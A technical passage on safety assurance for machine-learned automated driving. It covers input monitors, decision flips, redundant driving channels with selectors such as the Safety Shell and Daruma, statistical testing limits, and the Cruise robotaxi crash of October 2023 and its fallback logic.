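Such a structure lets a critic follow one line of argument to its weakest point. SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For the "only if" part, the developers derived the requirement that the component reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, and they offer the autoencoder as evidence that it does. The argument therefore treats ghost braking mainly as a problem of unfamiliar objects. If the detector mistakes something familiar-looking for a pedestrian, this requirement does not apply, and only the general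 limit of 0.1% false detections remains. The developers checked that limit in a world with five kinds of harmless object.

Manufacturers now have a common reference for such arguments in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance AMLAS has supported. The specification covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat separately, so engineers can analyse a flip within one framework even if they do not yet know which kind of failure caused it.

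ISO's summary of the document lists the main tasks over a component's life. Developers derive safety requirements, examine the quality and completeness of the data, add architectural measures to control failures, verify and validate the component, and collect evidence for an overall safety argument. An input monitor is one possible architectural measure. However, ISO says the document covers machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer who follows it still has to justify setting a threshold at 0.004 and missing 3.2% of pedestrian images. ISO was preparing a second part on general requirements, but in March 2026 it marked the project as abandoned.

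### Why ordinary-looking flips get through

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) distinguishes two weaknesses of learned systems. They may fail to generalise, reacting unpredictably to new events, or lack robustness, behaving inconsistently on similar inputs. An input monitor addresses the failure to generalise. A flip is an example of the lack of robustness, although unfamiliar data can also cause one.

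Let x and x′ be two nearly identical images on which the detector makes different decisions. The autoencoder receives only the image, with no information about the detector's decision boundary, so its scores s(x) and s(x′) will normally be almost equal and it will accept both images or reject both. If the object is unfamiliar, it rejects both, which catches the flip because SMIRK then does not brake whatever the detector decides. If the images look ordinary, it accepts both, and the flip carries through to the braking decision.

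Suppose a scarecrow in a jacket and trousers stands beside a bend, and the radar briefly places it on a collision course. The detector's confidence rises from 0.44 in one frame to 0.46 in the next, crossing the threshold of 0.448. The autoencoder reconstructs the scarecrow about as well as it reconstructs a man in similar clothes, with a score of 0.002 in both frames, so it does not flag the scarecrow as unfamiliar. The 0.02 rise in confidence therefore makes SMIRK brake at full force.

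The monitor also misses flips caused by a bit error in the detector's processor or by a software update, because neither changes the image. If the detector reacts to a parked car elsewhere in the scene, the monitor will probably miss that too, because it examines only the area around the supposed pedestrian. The monitor also has its own decision boundary. If an object's score moves from 0.0039 to 0.0041, the monitor switches from accepting it to rejecting it, and the rule about anomalies then makes the rejection permanent.

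Different weaknesses therefore need different remedies. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* suggests monitoring for unseen data when a network has not been trained on something relevant, such as a new road sign. For excessive sensitivity to small changes, which it calls brittleness, it suggests training on deliberately altered images and combining several sensors.

A mathematical proof would be stronger still. Paterson and colleagues describe formal methods that can guarantee that no change below a given size to a particular image will alter a network's output. But these methods cannot yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products, and they cover only the images someone has chosen to examine.

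### Newer monitors, and what they predict

Results from a full driving model suggest that an input's unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on VAD, an end-to-end model, using 5,119 frames from the nuScenes recordings. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 31% of the plans failed.

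A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Some monitors scored how unusual VAD's internal representation of the scene was. They achieved 0.500 with features from the front camera and 0.526 with features from a top-down view. A monitor trained on past failures, using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, achieved 0.900.

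The test put the novelty monitors at a disadvantage because its frames came from the same collection of drives as VAD's training data and probably contained little that was unfamiliar. In the same study, unusual inputs did help to predict errors in a network that maps lanes, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. The figure of 0.900 also needs careful interpretation, because many of the "failures" were harmless differences in speed from the human driver. When Advani and colleagues tested how well the same kind of monitor predicted which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, it achieved only 0.703.

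Other monitors estimate the planner's own uncertainty, which makes them more promising for near-ties. One method runs the planner several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how far the resulting plans spread. Another trains several copies of the planner and compares them, since the copies are more likely to disagree near a decision boundary. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2025) used both methods to predict which of the UniAD model's plans would come within a metre of another road user. The first achieved an AUROC of 0.640, and the second, with five copies and a rule that checked each one for overlaps, achieved 0.815. The paper's own monitor, a small network trained on UniAD's past errors, achieved 0.903.

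Even at 0.903, a monitor can raise many false alarms. When Xiong and colleagues set theirs to catch half of the dangerous plans, 37% of its alarms were false. About 8% of all plans were dangerous, so the monitor flagged roughly 2.6% of the safe ones. At two frames a second, that is nearly three false alarms a minute, although neighbouring alarms may belong to the same event.

The monitor was more useful in simulated emergencies, where the braking it triggered cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But about half the samples in that test were dangerous, so there were far fewer chances for a false alarm than on an ordinary drive.

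None of these experiments counted flips, so the share of flips that such monitors would catch is unknown. The experiments also scored each frame separately, which does not show whether a warning would come early enough. *SRP* (2026) tests monitors on 220 simulated routes with a more suitable measure, the number of seconds between the first valid alarm and the failure. A missed failure counts as zero. A flip caused by a brief near-tie may leave almost no warning time, because nothing unusual happens beforehand.

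SMIRK can leave the driving to a person when it detects an unfamiliar input, but a driverless car needs a fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes switching to a simpler, predictable driving path when a monitor detects an unknown scene. Its developers have tested the monitors individually, but have not yet tested the switch.

### How much driving a rare flip demands

If no monitor reliably catches flips, a developer can try to show by testing that they are rare enough. Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

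(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

SMIRK's 13 drives without ghost braking are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 21%. Even that bound would be valid only if the drives were a random sample of the situations SMIRK might meet, and the developerschose which combinations to test.

Suppose a developer wants to show that dangerous flips occur less than once per 100 million km. Then p is 1/100,000,000 per kilometre, and its cars must drive 300 million km without a dangerous flip. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need almost seven years. If one dangerous flip occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 474 million km.

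A system that averages one dangerous flip per billion km, ten times better than the target, would still have a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one in 300 million km.

The formula also assumes independent trials. A hundred cars that repeat the same commute will meet many of the same scenes, and a planner that behaves well at a junction on one day will probably do so the next. A large n can therefore be misleading. SMIRK's verification set contains 208,884 images but only three different people, so the sample size for testing how the monitor treats new kinds of clothing is closer to three.

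Retraining restarts the count of kilometres driven, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' calculation. The previous network's distance counts towards the retrained one only if the new version is at least as safe, which is what the developer is trying to prove. If the fleet of a hundred cars received a new network every month, each version would drive about 3.7 million km. A month without a dangerous flip would show only that such flips occur less than once per 1.2 million km, and the target rate is about 80 times lower.

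Developers can replay old recordings through the new network, which is much cheaper than driving. This shows which decisions changed on the recorded frames, but it can miss a change that occurs only on an input between two frames. Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS's deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release, and they list keeping the evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open problem.

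The obvious way to improve SMIRK would be to add construction workers to the training data. The hazards, limits and test scripts could stay the same, but the developers would have to retrain both the detector and the autoencoder, choose a new threshold and repeat the tests with people who weren't in either network's training data.

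## Several driving channels and a selector

An input monitor misses a flip between two ordinary-looking images, but a second driving system, built differently, may not flip at the same moment. Some designers therefore give the car several complete channels and a selector that chooses between them. If one channel's plan becomes dangerous, the car can switch to another and keep driving, whereas a car with one channel and a checker often has to stop. This helps only if the channels fail at different times and the selector can identify the faulty one.

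### Why a vote is not enough

Identical copies of a network change their decisions together, so comparing them reveals hardware errors but not these changes. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Safety Shell* that detecting a weakness in the network itself requires channels that perceive or plan in different ways.

Majority voting is hard to apply to different channels, however. Suppose a car with three channels approaches a stopped van. One channel plans to stop behind it, one to pass on the left and one to pass on the right. All three plans may be safe, but none has a majority.

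A majority can also be wrong. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a child crossing the street. Two of three channels detect the child, but only one plans to stop, so the car drives on if the channels vote on their plans.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers built redundant systems from different designs long before learned planners existed. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally safe response when its channels disagree.

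Both examples come from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

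Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 tests.

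The programmers often made similar mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

By contrast, another shared mistake rarely made programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer only in borderline cases because of rounding. Their programs failed between 71 and 206 times each, but two or more failed on the same test only eight times.

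Flips may follow the same pattern, though nobody has measured this. If a planner flips because two options are nearly tied, a differently trained planner will probably have its near-ties in different scenes. But if both planners learned from data that lacked a certain kind of scene, they may well both go wrong in such scenes.

Knight and Leveson concluded that different designs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews recent experiments with AI-written programs whose results are consistent with this. In one experiment, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half the improvement that independence would predict.

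### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, measured the correlation between the errors of different image classifiers. They varied the networks' training data, architecture and starting weights. Even between the most different networks, the correlation was close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks always fail together.

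If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 1% and independent errors, both networks fail in 0.01% of cases. With ρ at 0.6, both fail in 0.60% of cases, which is 60 times as often. The second network then works correctly in only about 40% of the cases where the first one fails.

This also affects how much testing a developer needs. In their most lenient scenario, Gottschalk and colleagues want to show that perception causes fewer than one fatal accident per 5 billion km. Testing the whole system would take about 15 billion km without a fatal accident. If the car has two independent channels and fails only when both do, each channel may fail once in about 71,000 km, and 261,000 km of testing per channel is enough. But if the correlation remained at 0.6 for such rare failures, each channel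 would need about 11 billion km of testing.

Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. Giving the networks different simulated sensors worked better, though not well enough to match independent channels. The study used small images of characters and everyday objects, so the figure of 0.60 may not apply to a car's perception.

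In a test closer to driving, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, gave seven object detectors the same images from the CARLA driving simulator and counted the errors they shared. YOLO is a family of closely related detectors, while RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD have different designs. The percentages are averages per image and include false detections as well as missed objects.

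| Detectors | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 76.8% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 72.9% |
| Three YOLO versions | 13.1% | 73.3% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 5.4% | 64.1% |

Different designs share fewer errors than related ones, but they still share many. Based on the figures for the two pairs, independent errors would have coincided in only about 3% to 4% of cases.

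In the last row, the three different detectors disagree in about 30% of cases, and the 5.4% figure applies only if the selector always picks a detector that is right. A simple vote can fall short of this. In Nagao and Machida's tests with five cameras and a single network, the extra cameras halved the share of errors common to every view, but the combined detections became less accurate under all three voting rules they tried.

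Some inputs cause errors in almost any design. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), a study of image classification outside driving, found that ten different networks all misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, mostly by confusing the same two classes, so a vote among the networks would have confirmed the mistake.

### How the Safety Shell chooses a channel

The Safety Shell compares plans with surroundings instead of comparing plans with each other. Each channel supplies a trajectory and a world model, which is its estimate of the surroundings, including where other road users will go. The selector tests every trajectory against every world model, so three channels require nine tests. For each moment in the next few seconds it calculates

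risk = sum over possible events of (probability × severity),

where an event could be a collision or a departure from the lane. A trajectory is unacceptable if the risk exceeds a set limit in any channel's world model.

If so, the selector calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car could keep following that trajectory and still avoid the danger by emergency braking. If there is no danger, this time is infinite.

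The designer also gives each channel a consideration time, with longer times for channels that drive better or more comfortably. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest basing the first estimate on how hard the channel should have to brake after taking over. For a car at speed v, a channel that should brake at a, and an emergency brake that reaches a_max, it is

(v / 2) × (1 / a − 1 / a_max).

At 20 m/s, with a at 3.5 m/s² and a_max at 8 m/s², this gives 1.6 seconds.

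The selector runs ten times a second and applies three rules:

- If a channel with a longer consideration time has a safe plan, the car switches to it, provided that enough time has passed since the last switch.
- If the current plan leads into danger, the car switches to a safe alternative once the last safe intervention time has dropped to that alternative's consideration time.
- If there is no such alternative and almost no time is left, the car brakes as hard as it can.

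### One of three channels flips

Suppose channel A is a learned planner and channels B and C are conventional ones. In Hanselaar and colleagues' simulations, the three consideration times were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds. A plan counted as safe if its last safe intervention time was at least 1.9 seconds. Emergency braking began at 0.4 seconds.

The car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary van, and A plans to brake. When the van is 70 metres away, A's plan flips to holding the same speed. B and C have the van in their world models, so A's new plan fails both their tests. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 metres, so at a distance of d metres the last safe intervention time is (d − 25) / 20 seconds.

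| Distance to the van | Last safe intervention time | What the selector does |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 2.25 s | Stays with A, whose plan still counts as safe |
| 60 m | 1.75 s | Stays with A, because B's consideration time is only 1.5 s |
| 55 m | 1.5 s | Switches to B, which must brake at 3.6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 1.0 s | Would switch to C if B had no safe plan; C must brake at 4.4 m/s² |
| 33 m | 0.4 s | Would brake at 8 m/s² if C had no safe plan either |

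Channel A has 0.75 seconds to correct its decision before the car switches to another channel. If the flip lasts only half a second, the car stays on A, which then has to brake at 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.9. The Safety Shell's wait ends while moderate braking is still enough, as long as another channel detects the obstacle early. Uber's system in Tempe also waited before braking, but its wait began when only very hard braking could help.

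Suppose the road is empty and A switches from cruising to braking at 8 m/s². Its plan causes no collision in any world model, so its last safe intervention time is infinite. A is also the preferred channel. None of the three rules applies, and the car stops in 2.5 seconds even though B and C both have safe plans to keep driving.

A lorry close behind could change this. If the world models predict that the lorry will hit the braking car, emergency braking cannot prevent the collision, so the last safe intervention time is zero and the selector switches to B at once. But if A is braking for an obstacle that exists only in A's world model, B's plan to drive on also fails a test, because in that model it hits the obstacle. If the supposed obstacle is close, the selector finds no safe channel and triggers emergency braking itself, even though the lorry is still behind.

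### When the selector flips

Like SafetyNet's fallback layer, a selector can flip when a measurement is close to a limit. Suppose noise in the distance measurement makes A's last safe intervention time waver between 1.45 and 1.55 seconds. With a single limit of 1.5 seconds, the selector would switch from A to B and back. If A wants to pass an obstacle on the left and B on the right, the car might start to weave.

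The Safety Shell prevents this with a margin. The car leaves A when the time for A's plan falls to 1.5 seconds, but doesn't return until that time reaches 1.9 seconds. In the simulations, the car also had to wait at least two seconds after a switch before returning to a channel merely because the designer preferred that channel. It could switch away from danger without waiting.

These measures do not help if A keeps producing a safe plan, regaining control and flipping again. Hanselaar and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that shortens a channel's consideration time:

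current consideration time = original time / (1 + k × g).

Here g is the number of recent checks in which the channel's last safe intervention time was too short, and k sets the strength of the penalty. In the van example, A is below 1.9 seconds for about 0.4 seconds, or four checks, before the switch. If k is 0.1, A's consideration time drops from 1.8 to 1.8 / 1.4 = 1.3 seconds. B, at 1.5 seconds, is now preferred, and the car stays with it.

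The penalty can itself make the car's decisions change without apparent cause. Once the four bad checks are too old to count, A becomes the preferred channel again, and the car may change its path although nothing on the road has changed. The penalty also does not account for needless braking, because g counts only dangerous plans. Its practical value is unknown, since Hanselaar and colleagues set it to zero in their simulations, which were too short for long-term preferences to matter.

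### What the simulations assumed

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with older designs in ten kinds of simulated test, most of them at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. They deliberately introduced errors, for example by removing a pedestrian from a channel's world model. The table covers the tests in which a channel missed an object or put it in the wrong place. The older design in the first column has a second world model but can only respond to danger by stopping.

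| Result | Monitor with emergency stop | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in first channel: collisions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error in first channel: journeys continued | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Same error in first two channels: collisions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Same error in first two channels: journeys continued | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The main benefit of a second complete channel, shown in the upper half, is that the car can avoid the danger and keep going. The lower half shows what happens when the channels share an error. The third channel prevented every collision because the researchers never gave it the error. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for estimating how often three real channels would miss the same pedestrian.

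Other tests added a non-existent pedestrian to the second channel's world model. On a straight road, the older design braked at 8 m/s² for this false alarm, while the Safety Shell's peak braking averaged only 0.2 m/s². But channel A, the preferred channel, never had the false detection, so the tests do not cover cases where channel A brakes for no reason.

### Daruma

Daruma, the design pattern that Fu and colleagues propose, builds on the Safety Shell, and some of the same people developed both. It runs the same tests of each plan against each world model, but also uses information such as how similar the channels' plans are, which channel the designer prefers, and whether ordinary fault monitors have raised an alarm. A component called safety fusion combines all this into a score for each channel, though Fu and colleagues do not prescribe a formula. The selector then uses the scores to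 choose a channel.

Counting similarity could help with needless braking. As an illustration, let a channel's score be

0.7 × safety + 0.3 × agreement,

where safety is 1 if the plan passes every test and 0 otherwise, and agreement is the share of the other channels with a similar plan. If A brakes on an empty road while B and C drive on, A scores 0.70 and the others score 0.85, so the car keeps moving. In the example of the child, the two channels that plan to drive on score only 0.15, because their plans fail a test. The channel that plans to stop scores 0.70 and wins, although it is outnumbered.

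This score would catch a flip in A's planner, but not a false detection by A. If A's world model contains a pedestrian whom B and C do not detect, B's and C's plans to drive on fail the test and the car brakes, whether or not the pedestrian is real.

Fu and colleagues looked for evidence that real driving systems have different weaknesses. They ran Baidu's Apollo, the open-source system Autoware.Auto, and openpilot through 11 scenarios at a simulated city crossroads and found 42 errors.

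| Error | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Non-existent object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, direction or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong class of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong forecast of another road user's path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The counts can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems were not tested on equal terms. Only Apollo displayed forecasts of other road users' paths, so forecasting errors could be seen only in Apollo. The Autoware version was designed for parking, while openpilot was designed for motorways and ran without radar.

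The individual cases are more useful. In one, a cyclist crossed quickly in front of the car, and Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had passed. Autoware had detected it earlier, so checking Apollo's plans against Autoware's world model could have caught a dangerous one. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming lorry would cross the car's path. If any world model could veto a plan, this error would also have blocked the other channels' plans to drive on.

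In this experiment, Fu and colleagues ran the three systems one after another while a script drove the car, so the selector played no part and no system took control from another. The results support the idea that the channels' errors do not always coincide, but do not show how often a selector would make the right choice.

Fu and colleagues also studied 32 videos of test drives by nine brands of automated car. They sorted the errors they found into 16 types, of which "counter-intuitive motion plan" and "indeterminate motion plan" are the closest to flips. None of the 42 errors in the simulation was of either type, so even the evidence for different weaknesses concerns perception and prediction rather than sudden changes of plan.

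*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires more agreement before the car responds. Its main channel drives with the combined data of all sensors, and a simple fallback takes over only when at least two individual sensor channels indicate danger. A false detection by one sensor therefore doesn't trigger the fallback, but neither does a correct warning that no other sensor confirms. The framework also limits how far redundancy can lower the standard to which each part must be built. ISO 26262 allows a lower standard for redundant parts only if each could meet the safety requirement alone, and uncertain perception channels cannot.

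### Designs in production

Companies that sell or operate automated cars also combine learned planners with other components, but they publish much less about how the selection works.

Nvidia supplies driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and the driver must stay attentive while using it. A learned end-to-end model does most of the driving, and a conventional rule-based system runs beside it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a separate evaluator leaves the learned model in control when confidence is high and otherwise switches to the rule-based system.

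This resembles a two-channel design with a strong preference for the learned channel. The two systems share the car's sensors, so a dirty camera could affect both. If the evaluator mainly used the learned system's confidence, it would miss a flip in which that system was confident both before and after. The CLA's five-star rating from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, which Nvidia has cited, covers the whole car and does not measure how well the evaluator chooses between the two systems.

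Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to correct a bad choice. In the approach Waymo described in December 2025, a large learned model interprets the sensor data and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer validates them before the car follows them. This layer arbitrates, but it is closer to a checker than to a second driving channel. As with SafetyNet, its value depends partly on how much perception it shares with the planner.

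Waymo has the strongest evidence of the three companies, because it has compared its crash rates with those of human drivers over tens of millions of driverless miles and reported far fewer injuries. The comparison covers the complete system, including the planner, the validation layer and the company's choice of roads, so it can't show how many dangerous trajectories the validation layer rejected or how many needless stops it allowed.

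Fu and colleagues describe Mobileye's True Redundancy scheme, in which one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. The two channels' sensors do not interact, and each channel builds its own world model. Glare that blinds a camera should therefore not affect the radar and lidar channel. Results from Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that using different sensors is a good way to reduce shared errors, but that the remaining correlation can be considerable.

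Mobileye uses three components, called primary, guardian and fallback, to choose between conflicting results. The guardian checks whether the primary's result is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses the fallback's result. This avoids the problem of voting on paths, because the guardian can accept a path on the left even if the fallback would have passed on the right.

The arrangement fails only if at least two of its three components are wrong, so if their errors are independent, it is as reliable as a majority vote among three. Mobileye's engineers have used similar reasoning to argue that they can test separate perception systems with far less data than they would need to test the combined system. The argument depends on nearly independent errors, which a developer has to demonstrate with measurements. It also depends on what counts as valid, because a guardian that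 looks only for danger will accept a needless stop.

### Wayve's case for a central learned driver

Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end models, argued in 2021 against dividing the driving task into components with hand-designed connections between them. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* holds that a fixed list of objects and labels can leave out information the planner needs. One of its examples is a person walking with a bicycle, whom a system with fixed categories may misinterpret, as Uber's did in Tempe.

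The Safety Shell and Daruma need this kind of list because they test trajectories against objects in a world model. A selector could still test an end-to-end model's trajectory against the other channels' world models. But if those models lack something that the learned planner correctly accounted for, the selector may reject a good plan. Wayve therefore wants to surround a single learned driver with simpler safeguards, each aimed at a specific kind of failure.

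This avoids some needless switching between channels, and engineers can understand and test each safeguard. But somebody has to anticipate the failure. A safeguard can stop the car from driving into a wall, but a flip into braking on a clear road is harder to describe. Wayve's paper also leaves open how developers could quickly revalidate the learned driver after an update, though Wayve expects useful methods to come from medicine, where approval relies on large amounts of evidence.

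For situations that no safeguard covers, the paper proposes that the learned driver should detect its own uncertainty. If it has no clear decision, a simpler system should take over and stop the car safely. A near-tie between carrying on and stopping counts as having no clear decision, so even a car that was about to carry on correctly could end up stationary in its lane.

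## When the fallback does harm: the Cruise crash of October 2023

When a checker, an input monitor or a selector finds no acceptable plan, the car switches to a fallback. In a driverless car, this is usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the car in a place or manner its designers judged acceptably safe. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, such a manoeuvre made a pedestrian's injuries much worse. Another car had thrown her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath.

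Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published its report, partly blacked out, in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timeline with a law firm's account of the same night. The table draws on both and gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

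| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (m/s) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 2.5 | She steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 6.0 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 6.7 | She pauses in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 7.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 9.7 m/s |
| −0.78 | 8.2 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 8.5 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
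| 0 | 8.3 | It hits her, and 0.23 s later a front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | up to 3.4 | It begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest about 6 m further on |

The robotaxi's learned prediction model had correctly forecast that the pedestrian would clear its lane, so the car kept accelerating while she crossed. It was also tracking the Nissan, whose forecast path and hers were consistent with a collision. But the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, so it did not check whether the Nissan might hit her. After the Nissan hit her, the software repeatedly lost track of her. The robotaxi finally braked for an unidentified object on the road ahead.

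Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would just have avoided contact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that reacted only to her landing would have had to brake immediately. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier. Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the collision even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

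A human driver would probably have hit her too. By Exponent's figures, a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, and only 2.9 seconds were available. But after feeling the impact, an attentive driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

### A frontal collision recorded as a side collision

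After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the type of object, the place of impact (front, rear, left or right) and the estimated severity. The software recorded a side collision, so it chose an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car out of traffic. The correct response was an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was.

Losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the choice of fallback, because the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person. Driscoll proposed a similar two-class scheme after the Tempe crash.

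The software inferred the place of impact from the woman's tracked position just before contact. She was then so low and close to the car that its body hid most of her from its lidar sensors. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, so a correct map might still have kept it stationary. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software therefore rejected the position. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

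A conventional fault monitor ended the dragging. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. Four seconds after the car had moved off, this mismatch triggered a degraded state that brought the car to a stop three seconds later. The monitor did not detect a person and was not designed to. Koopman notes that without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

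Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car's perception was inadequate for the situation, which is the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers.

Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 for the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. It said that with its updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the report how the new version distinguishes collisions after which a car should pull over from those after which it should stay put,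 or how often it would now leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily.

### Why a correct rule chose the wrong fallback

An engineer can read and test a rule such as "stay put after hitting a person head-on". But the rule works only if its inputs are correct, and these came from the perception system that had just lost track of the woman. Cruise redacted most of its description of that system, but robotaxis normally rely on neural networks to recognise objects in camera and lidar data. If the networks make an error, even a correct rule can make the intended safe response dangerous.

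When a person is near the corner of the bumper, a small error in their estimated position can also change the fallback. The system can classify a frontal impact as a side impact, which makes the car drive away instead of staying still. The published material does not show how close the robotaxi's estimate was to the boundary between the two.

Fallbacks are often needed when perception is least reliable. Suppose a car needs a fallback once per 100,000 km. If it chooses the wrong fallback one time in 1,000, it will do so once per 100 million km. If a collision has blocked the sensors or distorted their readings, and the choice is wrong one time in ten, it will do so once per million km. A developer who measures perception errors in ordinary driving will find the lower rate and may miss the higher one.

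SafetyNet's fallback trajectories have the same weakness. A separate sensor would help only if it could still detect the relevant object, which in Cruise's case was a person under the car.

### What each fallback needs

Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much driving ability the car had left. With a harmless fault, the car could finish its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. If its driving had become less dependable, it pulled over. After a partial loss of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. After a total loss, it stopped quickly in its lane.

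This ranking works when the car can detect what it has lost. On the night of the crash, the robotaxi detected no fault until its wheels began turning at different speeds, so the ranking gave no reason to be cautious before then. The next table compares the main options for a car that cannot detect whether its own perception is right.

| Fallback | What it needs to work | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|
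| Continue briefly | A recent, reliable picture of the road, and a problem that will soon pass | Anyone who enters the path |
| Slow down | Brakes, steering and some knowledge of the road ahead | People ahead if the car slows too little, and following drivers if it slows too sharply |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | Passengers, following drivers and people waiting for blocked emergency vehicles |
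| Pull over | Good perception on every side, an accurate map and free space | Cyclists and pedestrians at the roadside, and anyone beside or under the car |
| Hand over to a person | Someone available who understands the situation, and time | Everyone nearby until that person responds |

Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place than stopping in its lane, but it relies much more on perception. A car whose perception confidence has dropped may therefore be unable to pull over safely.

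Some researchers have tried to add less drastic options. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained several driving policies for the same task. A car turning left at a junction, for instance, could speed up to pass ahead of oncoming vehicles or slow down to pass between them. To keep a second policy from copying the first, they added a penalty:

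penalty = −α / (M + δ),

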